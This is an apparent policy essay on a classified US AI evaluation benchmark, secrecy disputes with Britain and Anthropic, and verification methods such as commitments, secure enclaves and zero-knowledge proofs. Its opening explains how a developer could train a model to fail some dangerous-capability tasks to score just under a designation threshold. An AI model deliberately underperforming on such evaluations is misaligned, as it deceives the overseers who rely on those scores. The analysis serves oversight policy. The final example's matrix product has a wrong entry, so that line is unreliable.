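Executive Order 14409 doesn't explain why the benchmark is classified. One likely reason is that developers can train a model to do well on a published test. In 2024, the British institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential for a similar reason, to prevent manipulation.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer may want a low score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benchmark has 200 tasks and the threshold is 120. A model that can solve 130 would be covered. A developer that knew the tasks could train the model to fail 11 of them. The model would then score 119 and avoid designation, but it would be just as dangerous outside the test.

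This argument for secrecy is weaker when the process is voluntary, because a developer that wants to avoid designation can decline to take part. It is stronger if declining would harm the developer, as the events of June suggest it might.

The other likely reason is that the test could help attackers. A realistic benchmark might use software flaws that nobody has repaired, or reveal which systems the NSA considers most exposed. This is a good reason to classify the tasks, but it does not apply to everything the government has kept secret.

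| Part of the process | What the public knows | What publication could reveal or damage |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | They measure advanced cyber capabilities | Unrepaired flaws; answers that developers could train against |
| Threshold | Nothing | A score for developers to stay just below |
| Framework for developers | Its title, date and length of seven pages | Perhaps some sensitive details, but probably little if it mainly covers procedure |
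| Names of trusted partners | Nothing official | Places from which a thief might steal access; companies' customer lists |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Nothing beyond the order's general aims | Very little |
| Legal basis | The order's general reference to the Constitution and laws | Confidential legal advice, but no obvious security risk |

The White House kept the framework from the public from the start, but did not at first claim it was classified. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official acknowledged that it was unclassified, but declined to describe its contents and said that officials were not "going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, several large technology companies went to Washington to review it, Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

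Showing the rules to only some developers created a commercial problem as well as a democratic one. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) noted that large companies had read the rules while open-source developers had mostly been left out. Large companies can prepare months ahead, while a small competitor may have to plan a release without knowing what the government will ask of it.

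In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), several U.S. senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to models. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex for sensitive parts if necessary. The same division would suit the White House's AI framework. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

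### The NSA as author and judge

One can accept that the benchmark should be secret and still doubt that one agency should control it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. The order actually makes several agencies responsible for the benchmark, and the NSA's director only decides which models meet it. But the objection largely stands, because the NSA is one of those agencies and has the most relevant expertise.

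Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres operate under long-term government contracts that restrict their other work. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Liu names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Government agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision.

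The proposal would help with measurement errors. Suppose the NSA scores a model at 62, above the threshold of 60, and an assessor repeats the test and gets 57. The agencies would have to find out why the scores differ before designating the model, whereas without an assessor the score of 62 would go unchallenged.

It helps less when the threshold is badly chosen. If models become dangerous at 45 points, an assessor who checks scores against the official threshold will confirm the wrong result every time. Liu's proposal mentions assessing the evaluation standards, which could address this problem, but only if the assessors' instructions let them challenge the threshold and the choice of tasks.

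Independence is a larger difficulty. These centres are independent of AI companies, but the objection concerns the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The department would choose the assessors and already pays them. The NSA itself sponsors one of Liu's candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so it is a poor choice for an outside check on the agency, even if its staff are excellent.

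Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and officials decide whether to authorise it. But FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so a cloud company can read them and dispute an assessor's interpretation, which a developer could not do with a classified benchmark.

The remedy therefore addresses the complaint about technical mistakes better than the one about concentrated power. It would address both more fully if an agency outside the Defense Department set the threshold, or if assessors could send written disagreements to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can read classified material. Liu's other proposal, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, is easier to adopt because it doesn't require revealing anything about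 the benchmark.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to obtain the unclassified parts through the Freedom of Information Act. It sent its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) to four agencies on 7 August, asking for the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority. It asked for the same details about participation in GOLD EAGLE, a software-vulnerability clearinghouse that the order also called for. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

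The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, arguing that the information would soon be out of date because developers release new models every few weeks or months. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) wrote for the group that Americans should not have to trust the administration blindly, given its record of retaliating against AI companies.

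By mid-September the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest. The pages showed that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions, but not what the framework requires.

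Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists each withheld document and the legal reason for withholding it.

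The index contains more information about the process than the 132 redacted pages. It lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft of an executive order from May. The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists it had received. This suggests that developers propose customers and officials approve them, although the index does not describe the procedure.

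The government's reasons for withholding the framework are harder to reconcile with its earlier statements. It relied partly on Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects national security information only if officials have properly classified it, but in August an official had said the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the seven pages may include classified details that the official did not have in mind. Either could be lawful, but the presence of classified details would not by itself justify withholding all seven pages, because the act requires agencies to release any part they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The government said no part could be separated in this way.

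Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these exemptions as of 6 November, and none appears to have followed by early December. A judge could read the seven pages in private and give the public an independent opinion on whether the secrecy was lawful, but the ruling would not assess the quality of the framework.

### What a developer can find out, and whether it can appeal

A developer can ask whether its model is covered and presumably gets an answer, but it may not learn the reason. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but does not require them to give a score, explain which abilities mattered or reply by a certain date. The framework may commit officials to more, and the companies that attended the August meeting may know whether it does.

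Even a full explanation might not reach the people who need it. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance. Officials could show the results to a few cleared employees, but those employees could not share classified details with the engineers who trained the model or built its safeguards. The NSA could reduce this problem by giving each developer an unclassified summary that included, for example, whether the model was far above the threshold or close to it.

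The order provides no appeal and states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer could not sue on the grounds that officials had misapplied it. The developer could decline to take part or ask the NSA to reconsider. If the Commerce Department responded with export controls, the developer would have few legal options, because the export-control statute exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency action. It could still bring constitutional claims. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whenever the government restricts a model.

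Companies that want early access to a model are in a weaker position than its developer. Protect Democracy pointed out that a company the government excludes cannot know why, or what it is missing. It may not know that anyone considered it, since the messages about trusted partners went to the AI developers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

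An appeal would correct only wrongful designations. A developer has a reason to object if the NSA wrongly designates its model, because designation may delay the release. If the NSA wrongly clears a dangerous model, the developer benefits and nobody else knows enough to complain. Outside assessors would be most useful for catching wrongful clearances, provided they examined models below the threshold as well as those above it.

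## When the request comes from another country

A second government testing the same models could catch some dangerous ones that the NSA wrongly clears. But a foreign inspector usually has weaker legal powers, because most of the company's staff, servers and records are outside its jurisdiction. The company may fear that a foreign state will misuse what it learns, for instance by spying through an unrepaired flaw or passing commercial secrets to its own firms. The company's home government may also want to decide which foreigners see a model, and when.

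Britain depends heavily on foreign companies' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the country's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. But the institute cannot require companies to provide their models, and in the autumn of 2026 the companies' goodwill was not enough.

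### The White House asks to go first

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in early September to submit its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the institute, and that people in Britain feared the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier AI. Anthropic had made the model available only to a set of American organisations. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them.

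*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The institute had been testing leading companies' models before release for years, so either American reviewers had gone first each time or the policy was fairly new.

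Nobody appears to have cited a law that required the companies to comply, but both knew about the June export-control directive. Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order to pull its top AI* that the directive barred every foreign national from two of Anthropic's models, including people inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. That category includes British testers. Anthropic complained at the time that the directive did not specify the security concern, and said that a government should block unsafe models only through a transparent process set out in statute (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

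The security argument for going first has some force. A model that is very good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it early, and a government would like to repair its own systems before anyone else can search them. But Britain also has systems to repair, so the same argument gives it a reason to want the model sooner. The argument also justifies only a delay, and only for models with strong cyber abilities. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, said AI companies' own security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, withholding a model from British testers removes one of the smaller risks of a leak.

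Going second can cost the foreign tester most of its value if the release date is fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company allows 30 days for testing, and that either country's testers would find a particular serious flaw in that time with probability 0.6. If both teams work independently for all 30 days, at least one finds the flaw with probability 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. Now suppose the Americans take the first 20 days and the British get the last 10. If each team has the same chance of success on any day, the probability that either finds the flaw is

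1 − (0.4^(20/30) × 0.4^(10/30)) = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

The two reviews together then find no more than one country would have found alone in 30 days. To get back to 0.84, the company would have to delay the release by another month or let both teams start at the same time. In practice a second team probably adds more than this, because it looks for different things. For example, the British institute also tests safeguards against biological misuse, which the American benchmark leaves out.

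The White House changed its mind within about three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of an 11 October Daily Telegraph report that American developers could again give the institute early access. Butcher credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. On 3 December Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), told an MP that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". He did not say whether it gets every such model or how many days it has with each. Britain regained its access by persuasion, so another administration official who objected could presumably persuade the White House to withdraw it.

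### The committee's letter and Anthropic's refusal

A parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's heavily redacted report on the pace of the company's research, which even the institute may not have. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) shows that the committee had already invited the four American companies to an evidence session in October, where it might ask whether the law should require safety tests before release. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, about the report. Faisal's *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (2026) says that Anthropic had until 4 December to supply the full text or justify each deletion.

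In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the day of the deadline. Her single explanation for all the redactions, much the same as Anthropic's earlier one, was that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. She did not call it a trade secret, which is a narrower legal category, and she cited no law that stopped Anthropic from sharing it. She acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify and described that as a trade-off Anthropic continues to assess.

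White also mentioned that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This is hard to reconcile with the refusal, because a legislature setting such a limit would need to know how to measure the speed, and much of what Anthropic removed was those measurements.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked again, this time for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee privately. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI firms put competition with one another ahead of public safety.

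Byrne has the stronger argument in principle, since Anthropic's stated reason concerns what competitors might learn, and they would learn nothing from a committee that kept the report confidential. Anthropic may have an unstated worry that the committee would not or could not keep it confidential. MPs and their staff do not normally hold security clearances, a committee decides for itself whether to publish evidence, and parliamentary privilege protects it from being sued if it does. Giving the report to one foreign legislature would also make it harder to refuse the next. The committee would need expert help to get much out of the report, since even METR found much of the evidence ambiguous.

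### What a Commons committee can compel

Byrne made an informal request, but his committee could issue a formal order because the House of Commons gives its select committees the power to send for "persons, papers and records". Disobeying such an order can be a contempt of Parliament, though the Commons last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880. In 2019 the House found Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, in contempt for refusing to appear before a committee, and admonished him. He became the prime minister's chief adviser a few months later.

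The power also applies only within the country. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, repeatedly declined to give evidence to the Commons committee on digital affairs. The committee could do little except announce that it would summon him when he next entered the country.

The same committee was more successful in getting documents from someone visiting Britain. In November 2018 it learned that Ted Kramer, the founder of an American software company that was suing Facebook, was in London. He had internal Facebook documents with him that a Californian court had sealed. The Commons sent an official to his hotel with an order to produce them. Kramer handed them over, and in early December the committee published about 250 pages.

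The case is an encouraging precedent for Byrne because it shows that a committee can get an American company's secrets from someone who has them in Britain. Anthropic's lawyers would probably read it as a reason never to bring the unredacted report to London. White runs the company's British business, so the committee could order her to attend, but she may not have the report. The committee also has no practical way to search files in San Francisco. The US Congress, by contrast, can subpoena Anthropic and ask American courts to enforce the subpoena. The British committee's real leverage is publicity and its influence on future law, including the statutory powers of access it discussed in November.

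### Huawei's evaluation centre

Britain has examined a foreign technology company much more thoroughly. In 2005 the telecommunications company BT chose the Chinese manufacturer Huawei as a supplier for its new national network. British officials worried that China might use the equipment to spy on or disrupt communications. Huawei and the government agreed on a compromise, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in November 2010.

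Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff, but they were British and held high-level security clearance. They could examine the source code, meaning the instructions as Huawei's programmers wrote them, for products that Huawei sold to British operators. They reported flaws to Huawei so that it could fix them, and to the operators so that they could protect themselves in the meantime.

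Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted employees of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to take over the centre's work. The National Security Adviser reviewed the arrangement and recommended closer supervision instead, partly because Huawei's own staff were more likely to get full access to its code and engineers. GCHQ took the lead in choosing the centre's senior managers, and a new oversight board began work in 2014, chaired by a senior GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy. Each year, security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre.

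Huawei took a risk in agreeing to this. GCHQ breaks into foreign systems as well as defending British ones, and since 2018 it has publicly described how it decides whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep the knowledge for its own use. In March 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA, GCHQ's closest partner, had broken into Huawei's servers, partly to learn how to exploit equipment Huawei sold to other countries. A flaw found in Banbury might exist in networks worldwide, and cleared British staff would know about it before Huawei's customers elsewhere did. The reporting rules made it more likely that Huawei would hear about flaws promptly, but gave it no proof that nobody had used one first.

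### Matching the code to the product

Reading the source code was the easier half of the centre's task. A telephone mast runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source code. A supplier could show inspectors clean source code and ship a binary made from different code.

The obvious way to check that a product runs the code the inspectors read is to compile that code independently and compare the result with the product's binary, bit by bit. If the two files match, the product runs the inspected code. A mismatch does not prove that anyone cheated, because compilers often insert the date and time or folder names from the programmer's computer, and a slightly different version of the compiler may arrange the same instructions in another order. The manufacturer has to remove all such variation before a mismatch can show that the code is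 different. Engineers call the result a reproducible build, and the oversight board called the property binary equivalence.

Because of the way Huawei built its software, the centre could not be confident that the source code it examined matched what was running in British networks. The board's reports describe old and unsupported tools, some of which produced different output from the same input, and poor records of which components went into which version. The centre also could not assume that two masts with the same model of equipment were equally secure.

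Even a match would have left some doubts. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that someone can alter a compiler to insert malicious instructions into programs whose source code is harmless. If the inspectors and the manufacturer use the same corrupted compiler, the two binaries will match even though both contain the malicious instructions. The chips may also have flaws.

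Britain had one advantage over a foreign tester of AI models, because the equipment stood on British soil and belonged to British operators. An inspector could take a binary from a working mast without asking Huawei. If 5 per cent of masts ran altered software (an invented figure), a check of 50 masts chosen at random would find at least one of them 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), provided that the inspector had a reliable binary for comparison. An American AI company's models run mostly on servers outside Britain. The file of model weights is fairly easy to compare with a copy, but the British institute cannot inspect a server in Virginia to check that it is running the weights, filters and settings that the institute tested. Cryptography may eventually allow such checks to be done remotely.

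### Only limited assurance

In its first three annual reports, from 2015 to 2017, the board was broadly satisfied that the arrangement was containing the risk. In July 2018 it said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. In 2019 it repeated this and found no material progress on the problems it had raised. It was unimpressed by Huawei's promise to spend two billion dollars over five years on improvement, because the company had not yet specified what the money would pay for.

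According to the 2019 report, the centre found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting connections, in one product. The copies were of four different versions, and there were hundreds of partial copies as well. When somebody discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, a company with that many copies has to find and fix them all, and is likely to miss some.

The board published counts and conclusions like these but not the flaws themselves, which were reported privately to Huawei and the operators. It said British experts did not believe the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state. The centre, which was set up to look for sabotage, had mostly found bad engineering. This is only partly reassuring, because a hostile state could get into the network through its many accidental flaws without planting any, and a planted flaw could easily pass for an accident.

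The centre never certified Huawei's equipment as safe, so it failed as a route to approval, and the failure was expensive for Huawei. Its critical reports helped Huawei's opponents around the world, while competitors, which had no comparable centre, attracted no comparable reports. An AI company that lets in more inspectors than its rivals runs the same risk of looking worse because people know more about it. But the centre did very well as a source of information. A board that included a Huawei executive regularly told the public that it could not vouch for Huawei's products.

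In May 2020, after Britain had been inspecting Huawei's equipment for ten years, the United States restricted the company's use of chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that oversaw the evaluations, concluded that it could not manage the risk of products redesigned around unfamiliar replacement chips. In July the British government therefore banned operators from buying new Huawei equipment for 5G networks after the end of the year, and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

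### Weapon locks for Pakistan

Besides examining a product it might buy or a model that might harm it, a state may have to decide whether to accept a safety device from abroad. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States feared that terrorists or rogue officers might seize one of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in November 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost 100 million dollars helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, fences, detectors for nuclear material, and training.

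American officials also debated whether to share permissive action links, the locks on their own nuclear weapons, with Pakistan. The lock sits inside the weapon and keeps its firing circuits from working until someone enters the right code. Many government experts wanted to offer the locks because an unauthorised launch by any country would be a disaster for everyone. Others feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the technology, since a good lock is closely integrated into the warhead's design. Lawyers raised the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts how the United States may help countries other than the recognised nuclear powers with their weapons. The administration did not share the locks.

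Pakistani officials, for their part, suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden kill switch, which would let Washington disable the weapons in a crisis. They could not easily have ruled this out by inspection, because such locks are deliberately hard to take apart, to make them harder for a thief to bypass, and the United States would not have wanted to explain every component. Pakistan has since said that it developed its own locks, which outsiders cannot check.

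Washington had reason for distrust too. It was never sure what its money had achieved, because Pakistan would not show Americans where its weapons were or how it had installed much of the equipment. The two governments still cooperated on fences and training, because each could judge them without learning the other's secrets. A Pakistani engineer can see how a fence works, and Americans can build one without knowing what is behind it.

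Foreign users of American AI have a similar reason to worry about controls they cannot inspect. The ability to take a model down quickly is a valuable safety measure, but as the June directive showed, it also lets the US government cut off a foreign hospital or ministry that depends on the model. Showing the foreign government the code would not help much, because the problem is who can give the order. An agreement on giving notice, or on who else must consent, would address that better.

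### Terms that both sides can accept

A company has an interest in admitting a foreign inspector if the benefit exceeds the probability of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do. This explains much of the difference between Huawei and Anthropic. Huawei stood to lose the British market and a reputation that helped it sell elsewhere, so it paid for its own inspection. Anthropic loses little except goodwill by refusing a committee.

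Suppose, with invented numbers, that goodwill in Westminster is worth $10 million to Anthropic. Sending the committee a full copy of the report carries a 5 per cent risk of a leak that would cost $1 billion. The expected cost is $50 million, so Anthropic refuses. If two or three MPs and a technical adviser instead read the report at Anthropic's London office, without taking copies, the risk might fall to 1 per cent. If Anthropic also removed the few details most useful to a competitor, a leak might cost only $200 million. The expected cost would then be $2 million, and both sides would gain from the meeting. The removed details might include the ones that matter, so METR should tell the MPs whether they do.

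The British institute could offer the White House something similar. If its testers use a model through a connection to American servers, they never hold the weights, so they cannot lose them, and the company can cut the connection if something goes wrong. They could start on the same day as the Americans and promise to report any flaws in widely used software to both governments at the same time. That would address the stated concern about securing American systems better than a delay does. The institute would give up some secrecy, because the company running the servers could record the test questions.

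Sharing the principle of a control is sometimes enough, because the other side can build its own. The Kennedy administration publicly described its weapon locks in 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy the idea. Soviet engineers could see the value of such locks without having to trust American ones. AI companies could likewise describe how a monitor or a halt mechanism works, and foreign developers could build their own versions without a hidden switch.

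Another method is to answer questions without handing over documents. Richard Ullman, a political scientist, reported in *Foreign Policy* in 1989 that American scientists had advised France on its nuclear weapons from the early 1970s through "negative guidance". The French described what they planned to do, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) possibilities, far less information than a technical report contains. The answer to a well-chosen question can still reveal a valuable secret, however.

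If Anthropic agreed, Byrne's committee could ask METR whether the redacted evidence made it more or less worried, whether that evidence included a forecast of further acceleration, and whether any of it contradicted Anthropic's public statements. None of the answers would help a competitor much. The committee would have to take METR's word for them, but MPs who read the full report without expert help would probably ask METR to explain it anyway.

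## Proving a claim without revealing the mechanism

A parliamentary committee questioning METR would have to rely on a go-between to check a claim about something secret. Physicists who work on arms control have looked for ways to check such claims without one. They usually consider a country that has promised to dismantle nuclear warheads. The country has to convince foreign inspectors that the objects it takes apart are real warheads without revealing the design.

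Past treaties avoided the problem by dealing with missiles and bombers instead of warheads, as *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* explains. Warheads are harder to check because a cheat can fake them in several ways. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* divides fakes into compositional hoaxes, which contain the wrong materials, and geometrical hoaxes, which contain the right materials in the wrong arrangement. A simple radiation detector could miss either kind, but a measurement detailed enough to catch both would also reveal how to build the weapon.

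### The information barrier

An information barrier is a sealed box that contains a radiation detector and a small computer. The computer compares the measurement with agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and lights a green or red lamp. Inspectors see only the lamp. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together.

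Both sides have to trust the box. The country that owns the warhead, the host, fears that a hidden memory chip or radio in the box will leak the measurement. The inspectors fear that the host can turn the lamp green with a secret signal. If one side builds the box, the other will suspect it. Once the box has measured a warhead, the host will not let the inspectors take the box home and open it.

The two sides can build ten identical boxes and let the inspectors choose one at random to use on the warhead and several others to dismantle. A single rigged box would have only a one in ten chance of being used on the warhead. If the host has rigged them all, dismantling a few should reveal the fraud, provided the inspectors can recognise an altered chip, which is difficult.

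### Comparing warheads with preloaded detectors

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the detectors never hold the secret. The inspectors first choose a reference warhead, for example by picking a missile at random from those in service. The host privately calculates how many neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead to each detector behind it. Before the test, the host loads each detector with enough counts to bring its expected total to the same fixed number.

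Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fixed total is 1,000. The host expects 300 neutrons behind a dense part of the warhead, so it preloads the detector there with 700 counts. It expects 800 behind a thin part, so it preloads that detector with 200. After the exposure, both detectors read about 1,000. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through the dense part, that detector reads about 1,150. The count's standard deviation is √1,000, or about 32, so an excess of 150 is very unlikely to be chance.

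The random variation in the readings could reveal something if it differed between detectors, so the host draws each preload at random from a Poisson distribution, which neutron counts also follow. Adding a Poisson count with mean 700 to one with mean 300 gives a Poisson count with mean 1,000, as does adding counts with means 200 and 800. An inspector who already believed the warhead was genuine could have simulated all the readings without taking any measurements. The readings are called "zero knowledge" because they therefore contain no information about the design.

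A dishonest host could prepare one set of detectors to suit the reference warhead and another to suit a fake, so the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind which object. Half the time, the sets end up behind the wrong objects and the readings reveal the cheating. If the two sides repeat the test ten times with fresh detectors, a dishonest host has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going undetected.

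*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) showed experimentally that this kind of comparison can confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. The detectors use a gel containing droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. They contain no electronics, so there is no chip in which to hide a switch or a memory. Both sides still have to trust the gel and the neutron source, but these are easier to examine than a computer.

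The method can also reveal part of a warhead's outline if an honest host positions it slightly wrong, because the readings come out uneven. The test shows only that two objects match, so the inspectors must have good reason to believe that the reference is real. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) simulated another technique, which distinguishes isotopes, and *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system* later tested it with a neutron beam. The host puts a secret filter in the beam along with the warhead, so inspectors can infer at most the combined mass and isotopes of the two. With one or two kilograms of plutonium in the filter, that total is too loose an upper limit on the warhead's contents to be useful.

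An AI developer can prove a claim without revealing the mechanism more easily than the owner of a warhead can, because software and data can be copied exactly and put through mathematical operations. The three main tools for doing this are commitments, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs.

### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets a company show later that a file has not changed. The company puts the file and a long random number through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any input into a short string, often 256 bits long. It publishes the string and keeps the file and the random number private. Later, it gives both to an evaluator, who repeats the calculation. If the strings match, the file is the one the company had at the start, because nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same string under a good hash function.

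The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if a company committed to a filter threshold that was a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

Commitments would improve several existing arrangements with little effort. California requires companies to keep the unredacted originals of their safety documents for five years. A company that published a hash of each original on the day it released the redacted version could not change the original afterwards without detection. If METR had published a hash of its full November report, a parliamentary committee that later received a copy could check that it was complete. An examiner could also commit to a hidden test before seeing a model, then prove later that nobody changed the questions to suit the result.

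A company can hash every record in a long log, then hash the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. To show that a particular record belongs to a log of a million records, it reveals that record and about twenty hashes, and keeps the other records secret.

A company can make a cryptographic commitment to a false log and later open it successfully, because a commitment does not show that the file is true. A company might also refuse to open a commitment, or commit to five versions of a document and later open the most convenient one. A single public register of commitments would expose the extra versions. Forcing a company to open a commitment would take a contract or a law, because the mathematics cannot do so.

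### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a walled-off part of a computer that runs one program and encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to test a secret model with a secret test. The company supplies the model's weights, and the auditor supplies the test program and the questions, which it has agreed with a regulator.

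The enclave starts from a public software image and generates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement of which program is running and which public key belongs to it. The company and the auditor each compare the attestation with the public image. If it matches, they encrypt their material so that only that enclave can read it. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, with a second attestation, stored in a public log, that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. Customers can later use the model in another enclave, which will not load weights whose hash differs from the audited model's.

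The enclave works like the information barrier, but it reports a score instead of lighting a lamp. Releasing only a score protects the model well, because a number between 0 and 100 with one decimal place can take 1,001 values, or about ten bits of information, while the weights of even a small model take up billions of bits. An auditor who could run thousands of different tests might learn considerably more, so the two sides should also agree on the number of runs.

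Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of using a conventional processor without an enclave, and adding the enclave roughly doubles that cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold on graphics processors that support enclaves, but these could not yet spread one enclave over several processors, which the largest models need.

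Because of the memory limit, Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model, which lowered its accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent. An attestation can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. A dangerous ability might show up only in the full model, which is the one customers would use.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has run a pilot with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The pilot used a small public model in place of a secret one, so it tested the procedure more than the security.

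Everyone involved has to trust the hardware vendor, whose secret key signs the attestations. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, for example by interfering with the computer's memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several vendors, which makes a result harder to forge but the company's weights easier to steal. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three enclaves independently has a 2 per cent chance of being broken. An attacker would have to break all three to forge a unanimous result, and the chance of that is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. But the company loses its weights if any one of them is broken, and the chance of that rises from 2 to about 6 per cent.

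A foreign government may also object that the main vendors of this hardware are American. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a set-up for parties who trust each other very little. It repeats computations on several different trusted machines, blocks access to outside networks and adds physical monitoring. This would reduce dependence on any one vendor, but the process would resemble a warhead inspection more than a convenient software service.

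### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the machine that did the calculation. The simplest part to understand is how someone can check a long calculation without repeating it. A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), and AB = (19 22; 43 51)

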